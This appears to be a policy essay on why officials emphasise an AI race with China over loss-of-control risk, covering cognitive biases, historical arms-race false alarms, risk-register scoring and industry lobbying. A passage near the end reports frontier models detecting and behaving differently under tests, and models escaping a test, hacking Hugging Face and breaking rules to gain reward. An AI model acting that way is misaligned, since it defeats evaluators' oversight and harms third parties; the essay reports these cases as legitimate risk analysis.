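The security dilemma can trap people who reason well. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued that leaders also reason badly, mostly in ways that favor hawkish views. In "Why Hawks Win" (Foreign Policy, 2007), they wrote that psychological impulses lead leaders to "exaggerate the evil intentions of adversaries" (quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*). *Hawkish Biases* (2009) gives their evidence at greater length. In it, they imagined a leader taking advice from a hawk, who distrusts the rival, and a dove, who is readier to compromise. They argued that seven biases make the hawk more persuasive than he deserves to be.

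| Bias | Example from research | Possible effect in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Positive illusions | 94 per cent of professors in a survey thought they taught better than their institution's average | Both sides expect to win |
| Fundamental attribution error | Readers assumed that essayists believed what they wrote, even when told that the essayists had no choice of side | A rival's hostile acts seem to reveal its character |
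| Illusion of transparency | Players in a game overestimated how easily others could spot their lies | Leaders assume the rival can see that they mean no harm |
| Loss aversion | People who owned a mug valued it at $7.12, and people who did not at $3.50 | Each side feels its own concessions more than the other's |
| Risk seeking in losses | Most people preferred a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $900 | The losing side fights on |
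| Pseudo-certainty | People ignored the uncertain first stage of a two-stage gamble | Leaders plan for the worst case as if it were sure to come |
| Reactive devaluation | Israeli Jews rated an Israeli peace plan lower when told it was Palestinian | A rival's offers seem worse than they are |

The fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances, matters most for judging intentions. In an experiment that Jones and Harris published in 1967, people read short essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed the writers' real opinions. Their guesses hardly changed when they learned that the writers had to argue an assigned position. When observers dislike someone, they also attribute that person's good behaviour to circumstances. Interviews with political activists in five Middle Eastern countries showed the same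 pattern. An official with this bias would see a Chinese military AI project as proof of ambition and a Chinese offer of safety talks as a manoeuvre, and would take both as support for a hawkish policy.

Thinking harder about rivals may not help. In another experiment, people who spent several minutes imagining the other players' motives and strategies became more suspicious of them. Intelligence analysts also imagine rivals' motives and strategies as part of their job, though with much better evidence than the players had.

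Overconfidence is a hawkish bias that makes leaders underestimate their rivals rather than inflate the threat, and some start wars for that reason. One kind of overconfidence, the illusion of control, may also help explain why officials write so little about losing control of AI. In experiments, people who were given a button and told to make a particular colour appear on a screen believed they had substantial control even when a computer decided the outcome. Kahneman and Renshon apply this finding to wars, but the same illusion might also lead officials to assume that American engineers will stay in charge of whatever they build.

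Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge limits to their argument. The experiments behind their seven biases did not involve conflict, and nobody can prove that a bias caused a particular decision. Experience seems to weaken some biases. Seasoned traders of sports memorabilia, for example, were less prone to overvalue what they owned. Culture may matter too, since one study found much less unrealistic optimism among Japanese people than among Canadians. Kahneman and Renshon find "no deep reason" why so many biases should favour hawks, and claim only that the pattern is intriguing.

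### Planning for the worst case

Pseudo-certainty shows how a reasonable precaution can turn into a prediction. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky described a game in which players have a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second stage. Before the game starts, players must choose between a sure $30 and an 80 per cent chance of $45 if they reach that stage. In their study, 74 per cent chose the sure $30.

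Kahneman and Tversky then offered the same odds in a single stage, as a 25 per cent chance of $30 or a 20 per cent chance of $45. This time 58 per cent preferred the chance of $45, which is worth an average of $9, against $7.50 for the other. In the two-stage version, people treated the $30 as certain, although they had only one chance in four of getting it.

Kahneman and Renshon think Israeli hawks made this mistake in the 1970s, when they opposed returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt. The territory would have been a great advantage in a war, but returning it could also make war less likely. The full calculation is

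P(defeat) = P(war) × P(defeat if there is a war)

and the hawks concentrated on the last term. Israel gave up the Sinai, and decades of peace with Egypt followed.

An official can make the same mistake by asking what China would do with superintelligence without asking how likely China is to build it first. People who fear loss of control can make it too, by dwelling on the disaster without asking how likely it is. Pseudo-certainty may therefore explain why worst cases get so much weight, but not why officials focus on the one in which China builds superintelligence first.

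### Harm with an author

One possible reason is that people seem to react more strongly to intentional harm, such as a Chinese attack, than to the same harm caused by accident, such as an AI failure. Criminal law also punishes murder more severely than a fatal accident. This distinction has a practical basis too, since an attacker who fails can try again in another way, unlike a faulty bridge.

Officials may react this way, but that is only a plausible guess, and the evidence that the reaction shapes security policy is weak. Kahneman and Renshon do not include it among their seven biases. Their closest experiment, on peace plans, shows that people care who wrote an offer, which is different from caring who caused an injury.

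If the guess is right, advanced AI would be especially easy to misjudge. Rendall and colleagues explain that a superintelligence could do great harm without hostility, by using resources that people need. They quote Stephen Hawking, who compared it to a person who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant. A superintelligence could adapt when people tried to stop it, as a human enemy can, but it might lack the malice that makes people take an enemy seriously.

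### The missile gap and the German bomb

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Belfield and Ruhl describe two false alarms. One was the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when leading American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). They feared that it could use this lead to blackmail the world or destroy American forces in a surprise attack, so they pushed for a crash programme to build more American ICBMs.

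Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser, had shared other experts' fear that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. According to his memoir, American intelligence found in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, all unprotected and at one site, while the United States had about 40 ready for use. Even if the Soviet total was several times what Ellsberg remembered, the United States would still have been ahead.

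CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that observers of earlier arms races could tell who was ahead by counting battleships, missiles or bombs. The missile gap shows that counting works only if someone can see the missiles. Decision-makers sidelined sceptics in the Army and Navy, and the US government kept the true state of Soviet forces secret for years. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the American crash programme hastened a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The Soviet Union was also building ICBMs, so American restraint would probably have delayed that world rather than prevented it.

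The fear of a German atomic bomb is easier to defend. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build a bomb feared that the Nazis would get one first. In June 1942, however, Hitler decided against a crash programme. His advisers thought a bomb would take three to four years, until mid-1945 at the earliest, and he needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, cost 0.4 per cent of US economic output in 1944. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without having built one.

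Belfield and Ruhl still think the scientists were right to start in 1942, because they knew so little about the German programme and a Nazi monopoly would have been terrible. They distinguish a mistaken sprint from what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls suboptimal arming, a build-up that poorly matches a state's security environment. The harder question is why the work continued once its original reason had gone. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan three months after Germany's surrender.

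Some of the article's claims about AI have held up better than others. In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl dismissed some of the "frothier" warnings about an AI gap with China, citing the American and allied lead in chips, research and talent. The lead in chips is still large, but Chinese models are now much closer to American ones, as the reaction to DeepSeek showed. Belfield and Ruhl also repeated a warning from the AI expert Missy Cummings that AI advances are easy to fake and that other countries might spend heavily to copy them. This is less of a worry with models anyone can download and test, but it still applies to secret ones.

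### Rivals that leaders underestimated

Kahneman and Renshon mention two cases in which leaders were not suspicious enough. In one, many European politicians in the 1930s excused Hitler's actions as a reaction to the Treaty of Versailles, when his character would have explained them better than his circumstances.

In 1950 American-led forces in Korea advanced towards the Chinese border. China had warned that it would intervene, but Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, thought the Chinese could not possibly see the advance as a threat. China sent almost 800,000 troops and drove the Americans back south of Seoul. Acheson misjudged the danger partly because he could not see how threatening his own side looked. A government that makes this mistake can provoke a rival and be unprepared when it responds.

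The Soviet Union is a third case. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, as Belfield recalls in *Nathan Sears* (2023), a tribute to a fellow researcher. Anyone who took the treaty as proof of Soviet restraint was badly wrong.

These examples don't show how often governments overestimate or underestimate their rivals, because the writers chose them to illustrate an argument. A fair count would also be difficult, because if a military build-up deters an attack, historians may conclude that the fear of one was exaggerated.

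### Why an enemy outranks a shared danger

Macrosecuritisation means declaring an emergency on behalf of something larger than a single state, in the extreme case all of humanity. The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears wrote his doctoral dissertation on why governments so often fail to take extraordinary action against dangers to everyone. He studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in 1942–46, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. The dissertation's abstract appears on a memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*.

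Sears describes two competing views that great powers can take of such a danger, as a threat to humanity or as a matter of national survival. In his theory, which view prevails depends on the stability of the balance of power, the influence and interests of domestic groups, and leaders' beliefs about threats. Macrosecuritisation fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

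No world authority can declare an emergency for humanity, so the great powers have to agree that one exists. A president can order more missiles without asking anyone abroad, but controlling a shared danger requires cooperation from the rival the president trusts least. Each habit that makes the rival look worse, or its offers less sincere, makes the shared danger harder to control.

Matthew Rendall, who built on Sears's work, summarises his 2026 article on the history of the atomic bomb in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*. Many leading scientists wanted international control of atomic energy, but President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. People at first disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity. By the time most recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around it, and getting rid of it had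 become costly and difficult. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows how harmful it will be.

Rendall adds that nuclear deterrence probably makes major wars rarer, but that a war would be far worse if deterrence failed. The risk in any one year can seem tolerable even if failure is likely in the long run. With a constant 1 per cent risk each year, for example, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be about 63 per cent. Each generation enjoys most of the benefits and passes much of the risk to the next. In surveys, many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war could well kill them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. It seemed distant, and they saw nothing they could do about it. Rendall thinks AI could become entrenched in a similar way if each step towards more capable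 systems is profitable and seems fairly safe.

But rivalry does not always defeat cooperation. The superpowers agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, though cheating followed, and Belfield suggests that their limits on anti-missile defences were another success. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find existing explanations of the failures unconvincing. They look instead at how people think about time, because an existential threat implies that humanity's time may be limited.

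Security policy made in humanity's name could also be dangerous. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether it would protect people or simply extend power across the globe. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather manage AI through ordinary policymaking than declare an emergency on behalf of a nation or humanity.

### Telling prudence from bias

The German case shows that a fear can be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong, so a judgement about Chinese AI is best assessed by how the official reached it. The peace plan experiment suggests one check, which is to change the country named in the evidence. If an official would see an American company's purchase of 50,000 chips as ordinary business, they need a further fact, such as an army contract, to treat a similar purchase by a Chinese company as a military project. Such a fact may exist, but the official should be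 able to name it.

A prudent official would say in advance what evidence would raise or lower alarm about a rival, and would record colleagues' disagreements. Otherwise, both high and low Chinese spending can seem to justify alarm. Politicians may have partisan reasons to keep alarm high, and companies may have commercial ones.

Analysts also need to estimate the probability of the worst case. Chinese domination through AI would require several steps to go right for China, including control of the system itself. If there were four steps, and each had a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, and the real ones could be much higher or lower.

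A 6 per cent chance of foreign domination would still justify heavy spending on defence, so a careful official could well be a hawk. But they would also have to estimate how China would respond to each American measure and how much a faster American programme would increase the risk of losing control of AI. An assessment that describes the danger from China as vividly as possible but treats the risk of losing control as zero is biased, even if China later proves as hostile as assumed.

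## Why an unprecedented risk is hard to score

To weigh a worst case properly, an official needs some idea of how likely it is and how bad it would be. Governments have standard methods for estimating both, but these work best for events that have happened before. No severe loss of control over AI has happened, and officials may write little about the risk because they don't know how to assess it.

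### How Britain scores a risk

In the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023), officials describe their method in detail. The department responsible for a risk writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version after discarding highly unlikely variations. It has to base the scenario on evidence such as intelligence reports, data or historical precedent. It then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years, or within two years for malicious acts. Officials turn their estimates of likelihood and impact into scores:

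| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The overall impact score covers many kinds of harm, including deaths, costs and damage to essential services, the environment and foreign relations. Officials plot the two scores on a five-by-five matrix and rate their confidence in each, so they can include a risk even when the evidence is weak.

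AI does not appear on the matrix, which is for "acute" risks, discrete events that need an emergency response. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) classes AI's evolving impact as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge like climate change. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* explains that probability-based scoring works less well for systemic, lasting problems, so officials use scenarios and workshops instead. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) takes the same approach to planning for AI.

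Scenarios suit gradual effects such as the spread of disinformation. But a sudden loss of control would be a discrete event, which the government defines as an acute risk. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), that the science and technology department already had them in a separate AI risk register. British officials have therefore considered the danger, but outside the main document that emergency planners use.

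They score some other events that have never happened. The 2026 guide gives "disease X", a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, a 5 to 25 per cent chance within five years. The pathogen is hypothetical, but there have been many pandemics. Nuclear miscalculation between other countries is a harder case, because no country has ever started a nuclear war by mistake, but it is also on the matrix.

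### American words and RAND's missing number

American intelligence analysts express probability in standard phrases. ICD 203, a 2015 directive on analytic standards, defines "likely" as 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certain" as 95 to 99 per cent. The lowest phrase, "almost no chance", means 1 to 5 per cent. Analysts therefore have no standard phrase for a chance of one in 1,000, although a chance that small matters a great deal if millions of people could die.

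The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the homeland security secretary and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to assess dangers over the next 30 years that could set back or end human civilisation. A research centre that RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security carried out the assessment. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covered AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

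Willis and colleagues put the chance of a supereruption at about one in 15,000 a year, and expected an asteroid big enough to devastate a country to hit about once every 100,000 years. For nuclear war this century, they reported estimates from negligible to over 80 per cent. They gave no figure for AI and called the likelihood of a catastrophe "deeply uncertain". Decision analysts use this term when experts don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works or how likely its outcomes are. Willis and colleagues gave two main reasons. The risk depends on what people decide about safety and use, and there is little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling to go on.

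Although they gave no number, they warned that AI could increase the risk of nuclear war and pandemics, destabilise society and possibly lead to "human disempowerment". Their possible remedies included human oversight, the ability to roll back a system, and a pause in AI development until safety protocols exist. But they left the response and recovery section blank because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. This is a serious difficulty for a disaster agency, which can stockpile food and medicine for a pandemic but would not know what to store for a loss of control.

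### Loss of control on a five-by-five matrix

An invented example shows how much a risk's score depends on the missing probability. Suppose that a loss of control would kill 10 million people in Britain, and that its annual probability, p, is between one in 100,000 and one in 100. The chance of at least one loss of control in five years is 1 − (1 − p)^5, and the expected number of deaths a year is p × 10 million.

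| Annual chance | Chance within five years | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 1 | 5 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 1 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 2 | 5 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 3 | 5 | 100,000 |

From the first row to the last, expected deaths rise a thousandfold, but the likelihood score rises only from 1 to 3. Disease X, with 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, ranks higher in every row. On RAND's figures, loss of control in the first row would be about as likely as an asteroid that destroys a country. In the second row it would be more likely than a supereruption, and in the last it would be as likely as an asteroid that destroys a city, which RAND expects about once a century.

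The cap on the impact scale distorts the ranking further, because any event that kills more than 1,000 people scores 5, however many more it kills. An industrial accident that would kill 2,000 people and has a one in 100 chance of happening each year would score 3 for likelihood and 5 for impact. That ranks it above loss of control in the first three rows and level with it in the fourth. But the accident's expected toll is 20 deaths a year, and even in the first row, loss of control has five times that. Each step on the scale for deaths is about five times the last, so if officials extended the scale, the accident would still score 5 for impact but loss of control would score 10.

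The cap makes sense for emergency planning, because hospitals and rescue services can do only so much in any disaster. It makes less sense for deciding whether a company should train a dangerous model, since prevention is worth far more when 10 million lives are at stake than when 2,000 are. But without the cap, anyone could move a favourite hazard up the list by imagining a larger disaster, and nobody could check the figure.

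### Estimates without a track record

Surveys are one way to estimate the missing probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A separate group was asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The first outcome includes the second, so the second cannot be more likely, and the answers therefore depend partly on the wording. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent of researchers in the same survey thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

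In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists debated such risks with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of argument hardly brought the two groups closer. Spread evenly over the period, their estimates are about one in 2,600 and one in 20,000 a year. Both would get the lowest likelihood score on the British matrix, so the matrix would not show the eightfold difference between them.

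Both surveys predate the current generation of models, but newer surveys would have the same basic weakness, because nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about the end of the century. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years.

An AI catastrophe also has no base rate, meaning the frequency of an event in comparable past cases. Geologists can estimate the risk of a supereruption by counting past ones. No AI catastrophe has occurred in the four years since the release of ChatGPT, but that rules out very little. Even if the annual risk were 50 per cent, the chance of getting through four years unharmed would be 6 per cent. Ruling out an annual risk of one in 100 with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and AI would have to stay the same throughout.

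Engineers can sometimes estimate a risk without a base rate. In 1975 a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The researchers calculated this from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, and from the likely mistakes of operators. AI developers cannot do the same, because a model has no parts with known failure rates and they often can't explain why it produced a particular output.

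### The other speculative loss

The same difficulties apply to estimating the harm of losing the race. No country has lost a race to AGI, so there is no base rate for what happens to the loser. If officials left out dangers they could not score, they would be just as vague about the harm of coming second. Yet the Action Plan and the 2026 threat assessment both write confidently about the benefits of leading without estimating their size.

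In 2025 the intelligence agencies judged that China "almost certainly" has a strategy to take the lead in AI, which under ICD 203 means a probability of at least 95 per cent. That probability applies to the existence of a Chinese plan, for which there is good evidence, and not to how much Americans would be harmed if it succeeded. A reader can easily assume the agencies are as confident about the harm.

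The difference probably arises because a race gives analysts things to count. They can report that a Chinese model trails by eight months, or that a Chinese data centre has 7 per cent of the capacity of an American one. These figures make a briefing look solid, but they measure only the distance between the competitors. They help analysts estimate how likely China is to catch up, but are almost no help in predicting what would happen if it did. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and assessments of its capabilities are often wrong, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

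Until recently, there were few accepted ways to measure the risk of losing control of AI. In a paper for its 2023 summit on AI safety, the UK government wrote that universally agreed metrics for especially dangerous characteristics "do not yet exist". The government could not rule out an existential threat from future AI, though it noted that many experts thought one highly unlikely. The House of Lords Library describes the pathways to loss of control as theoretical, and their likelihood and impact as uncertain.

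Loss of control is hard to score, which explains why it has no number but not why officials say so little about it. RAND now works on the strategic side of the question under much the same uncertainty. The page for RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* introduces a September 2026 paper on superintelligence with the question of how the United States can "secure geopolitical advantage" amid "profound uncertainties". RAND can study how to gain an advantage without first calculating what it would be worth, and officials could likewise plan against loss of control without first scoring it.

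### What tests and incidents have changed

Evaluators can now measure some of the abilities an AI system would need to escape human control. For example, UK AISI's simulated network attack scores a model's hacking ability by how many of 32 steps it completes. But the risk also depends on whether a system would use these abilities against its operators' wishes.

Testing whether a model is safe is much harder than counting chips, because the test itself can change how the model behaves. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can frequently detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. Good behaviour in a test might mean that a model is safe, or only that it detected the test.

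In August 2026, OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR published separate reports on how OpenAI's models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite these reports, along with one from UK AISI, as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to get reward, the signal that developers use to train them. Because a small escape of this kind has already happened, an official could now put it in the register's highest likelihood band, though its impact score would be modest. A severe escape, in which people never regain control, still has no precedent.

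Small incidents can help estimate the chance of large ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long studied mishaps at reactors and calculated how likely each was to lead to core damage. To do this for AI, analysts would need to know how many times models had run without trouble, which only the companies can tell them. They would also need an agreed account, which nobody has, of the steps between a model hacking one company and escaping control for good.

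### Fearon's doubt and Wiener's answer

Some scholars doubt that anyone can reason usefully about superintelligence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon asks how we can define something that "by hypothesis, we cannot currently conceive of". Rendall and colleagues interpret this as an argument for discounting the threat, and reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They write that viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk.

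The reply correctly shows that Fearon's question isn't evidence that the probability is low. But the reply doesn't show that it is high, because the example of viruses leaves out the many dangers people have imagined that never appeared.

Fearon's doubt also weakens the case for racing. If nobody can reason about superintelligence, we can't know that the first country to build it would dominate the rest. Fearon is sceptical that it would, arguing that even a country with huge advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. A disarming first strike would be extremely complex and impossible to rehearse realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep its systems off any network. He worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological and chemical weapons. An official who accepted all of Fearon's argument would worry less about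 both losing control of a superintelligence and China building one first.

"The Tragedy of the Uncommons" (2016), by the American legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, offers a broader explanation for the neglect of extreme risks. People tend to worry about dangers they can easily recall, and nobody can recall a catastrophe that has never happened. They also tend to feel numb when there could be millions of victims. The threat of lawsuits or punishment does little to deter people from causing a disaster that the courts might not survive. The public is often more alarmed than experts about ordinary risks, but Wiener thinks the reverse is true of very rare ones.

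His first point may help explain why the race seems less speculative than it is. No country has lost a race to AGI, but American officials can picture another rival getting ahead because they remember Sputnik and the fear of a German atomic bomb, whereas loss of control mostly brings films to mind.

Societies usually learn to manage a danger by living through smaller versions of it. Britain's 2026 register has a new entry on digital failures that draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. British planners had based their pandemic scenario on influenza and broadened it only after Covid-19. Wiener argues that the best reason to take precautions against an extreme catastrophe, stronger than uncertainty alone, is that nobody may get the chance to learn from it. But he also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely. An American slowdown might reduce the risk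 of losing control of AI while giving China time to catch up, so officials would need at least a rough estimate of both dangers before choosing.

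## How companies and funders promoted the race

Officials who can't estimate the dangers of advanced AI themselves have to ask others, and the people who know the technology best mostly work for companies that sell it. On 21 January 2025, the day after attending President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." His company had won a $249 million Pentagon deal three years earlier, so he had an obvious interest in the message. The president may well have agreed with it already.

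"When the Chips Are Down" (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is the most detailed account of the industry's part in promoting the race. Liu also wrote an article based on it for Transformer, which Hashim edits. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, and Liu discloses that the foundation is one of the organisations whose influence the article describes. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. All four criticise the race framing, so their examples are probably more one-sided than a random sample would be.

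### An argument older than ChatGPT

In April 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg, who had courted the Chinese government two years earlier, told them that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". A press photographer captured his notes, which included a reply to any proposal to split up his company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

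The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, collects later versions of the argument. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that new competition laws would damage national security, partly because they would restrict mergers by American companies but not by foreign ones. Twelve former security officials then made a similar case in a letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. The following year a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the AI race as an argument against a federal privacy bill. Beijing was then fining Alibaba and Tencent and tightening its data protection rules, which weakened the claim that China left its own companies alone.

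None of this concerned catastrophic risk. But when legislators turned to the safety of advanced AI, lobbyists had a reply they had already used on other subjects.

### Eric Schmidt's commission and the Pentagon's suppliers

The National Security Commission on AI gave the argument official standing. Congress created it in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The other commissioners included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, all of which sell computing services to the government. In their 2021 report, the commissioners called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making machines. The commission closed that October, the same month that Schmidt and a commission colleague founded the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project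 to pursue the same goals.

Schmidt has interests beyond winning contracts. Northrop (2022) recalls in *The Bridge Builder* that Schmidt wanted Google to stay in China even after a major cyberattack on the company in 2009, because he thought its presence would help make the country more open. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Schmidt argued for preserving American leadership but also wrote that "rivals should explore limits on AI capabilities". Still, he had technical authority, a fortune and a public office, and few officials had the expertise to contradict him. Northrop reports complaints that he had too much influence.

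The Pentagon's suppliers had a more direct interest in promoting the race. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, a figure that would be hard to defend if it included private investment. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

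That sequence is consistent with successful lobbying, but also with a government buying what it already wanted. Mark Esper, then defence secretary, had made the sellers' argument himself in 2019, when he publicly urged technology companies to work with the armed forces on AI and warned of China's ambitions.

### State laws, elections and lobbyists

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill, arguing that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though this doesn't show that the China argument persuaded him.

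AI companies and investors then used the same argument in elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised over $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Stan (2026) explains in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that funds with such backers aimed to block state rules on AI and to punish lawmakers who promoted them. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors gave over $180 million to political funds before the 2026 midterm elections. That total includes money from Anthropic, which often wants different policies from the other donors.

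OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft together spent about a tenth as much on federal lobbyists as the political funds received. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years. In the second quarter, Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

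The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes another jump in AI companies' lobbying spending in the third quarter, as both parties criticised the industry and regulation seemed more likely. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, more than any other big technology company.

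These totals overstate how much companies lobby about AI. In *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper from Georgetown University, Dinesh examined the 2024 filings of eight companies. Only 84 of the 401 bills and resolutions they listed had AI or a related term in the title. None of the seven bills Palantir lobbied on did, because the company concentrated on defence and foreign policy. But a search of titles misses some AI lobbying, since a defence bill can contain a lot of money for AI.

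### OpenAI's list of requests

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what to put in its AI Action Plan and received 10,068 responses, according to NITRD, the federal office that handled the request. OpenAI (2025) began its response by quoting President Trump on America's "global dominance", then warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

Liu counts more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission. The word "China" appears only about three times, so the count is right only if it includes "PRC" and "CCP", the initials of the Chinese state and its ruling party. But Liu's larger point is right, because OpenAI used the rivalry with China to support all five of its proposals. It wanted the federal government to protect companies from state AI laws in return for information they would share voluntarily, and said that the 781 AI-related bills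 introduced in the states that year could undermine American leadership. It also wanted faster permits, more government purchases, and export rules that would help American companies sell AI to friendly countries.

Companies made the race argument most dramatically about copyright. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American companies lacked "fair use access", then "the race for AI is effectively over". A court could accept all of OpenAI's claims about China and still conclude that the company should pay the people whose work it uses.

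### One race, opposite requests

Companies that agree that America must win often disagree about how.

| Organisation | Request | Argument about China |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | tighter controls on chip exports | China could overtake America if it built powerful AI first |
| Nvidia | looser controls on chip exports | America wins by sharing its technology with the world |
| OpenAI | the right to train on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the same data anyway |
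| Andreessen Horowitz | no compulsory safety tests in California | the law would let China take the lead |
| Scale AI | more military spending on AI | China spends three times as much |

Each organisation's request matches its business. Nvidia sells chips. Anthropic buys them and competes with Chinese developers, so export controls hold back those rivals and may leave more chips for American customers. Just Security compared a selection of the 2025 submissions and found concern about China in nearly all of them. Anthropic wanted new agreements between governments to stop chip smuggling, while Google warned that export rules could burden American cloud companies.

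Companies also disagree about openness. In a July 2026 letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others called for wider use of open-weight models. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to Scott (2026). Someone who also wants American leadership, but worries mainly about Chinese companies copying American models, could want fewer open models. Four days after the letter appeared, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development. It drew more than 1,300 signatures, so the industry's lobbyists don't represent the views of all its engineers.

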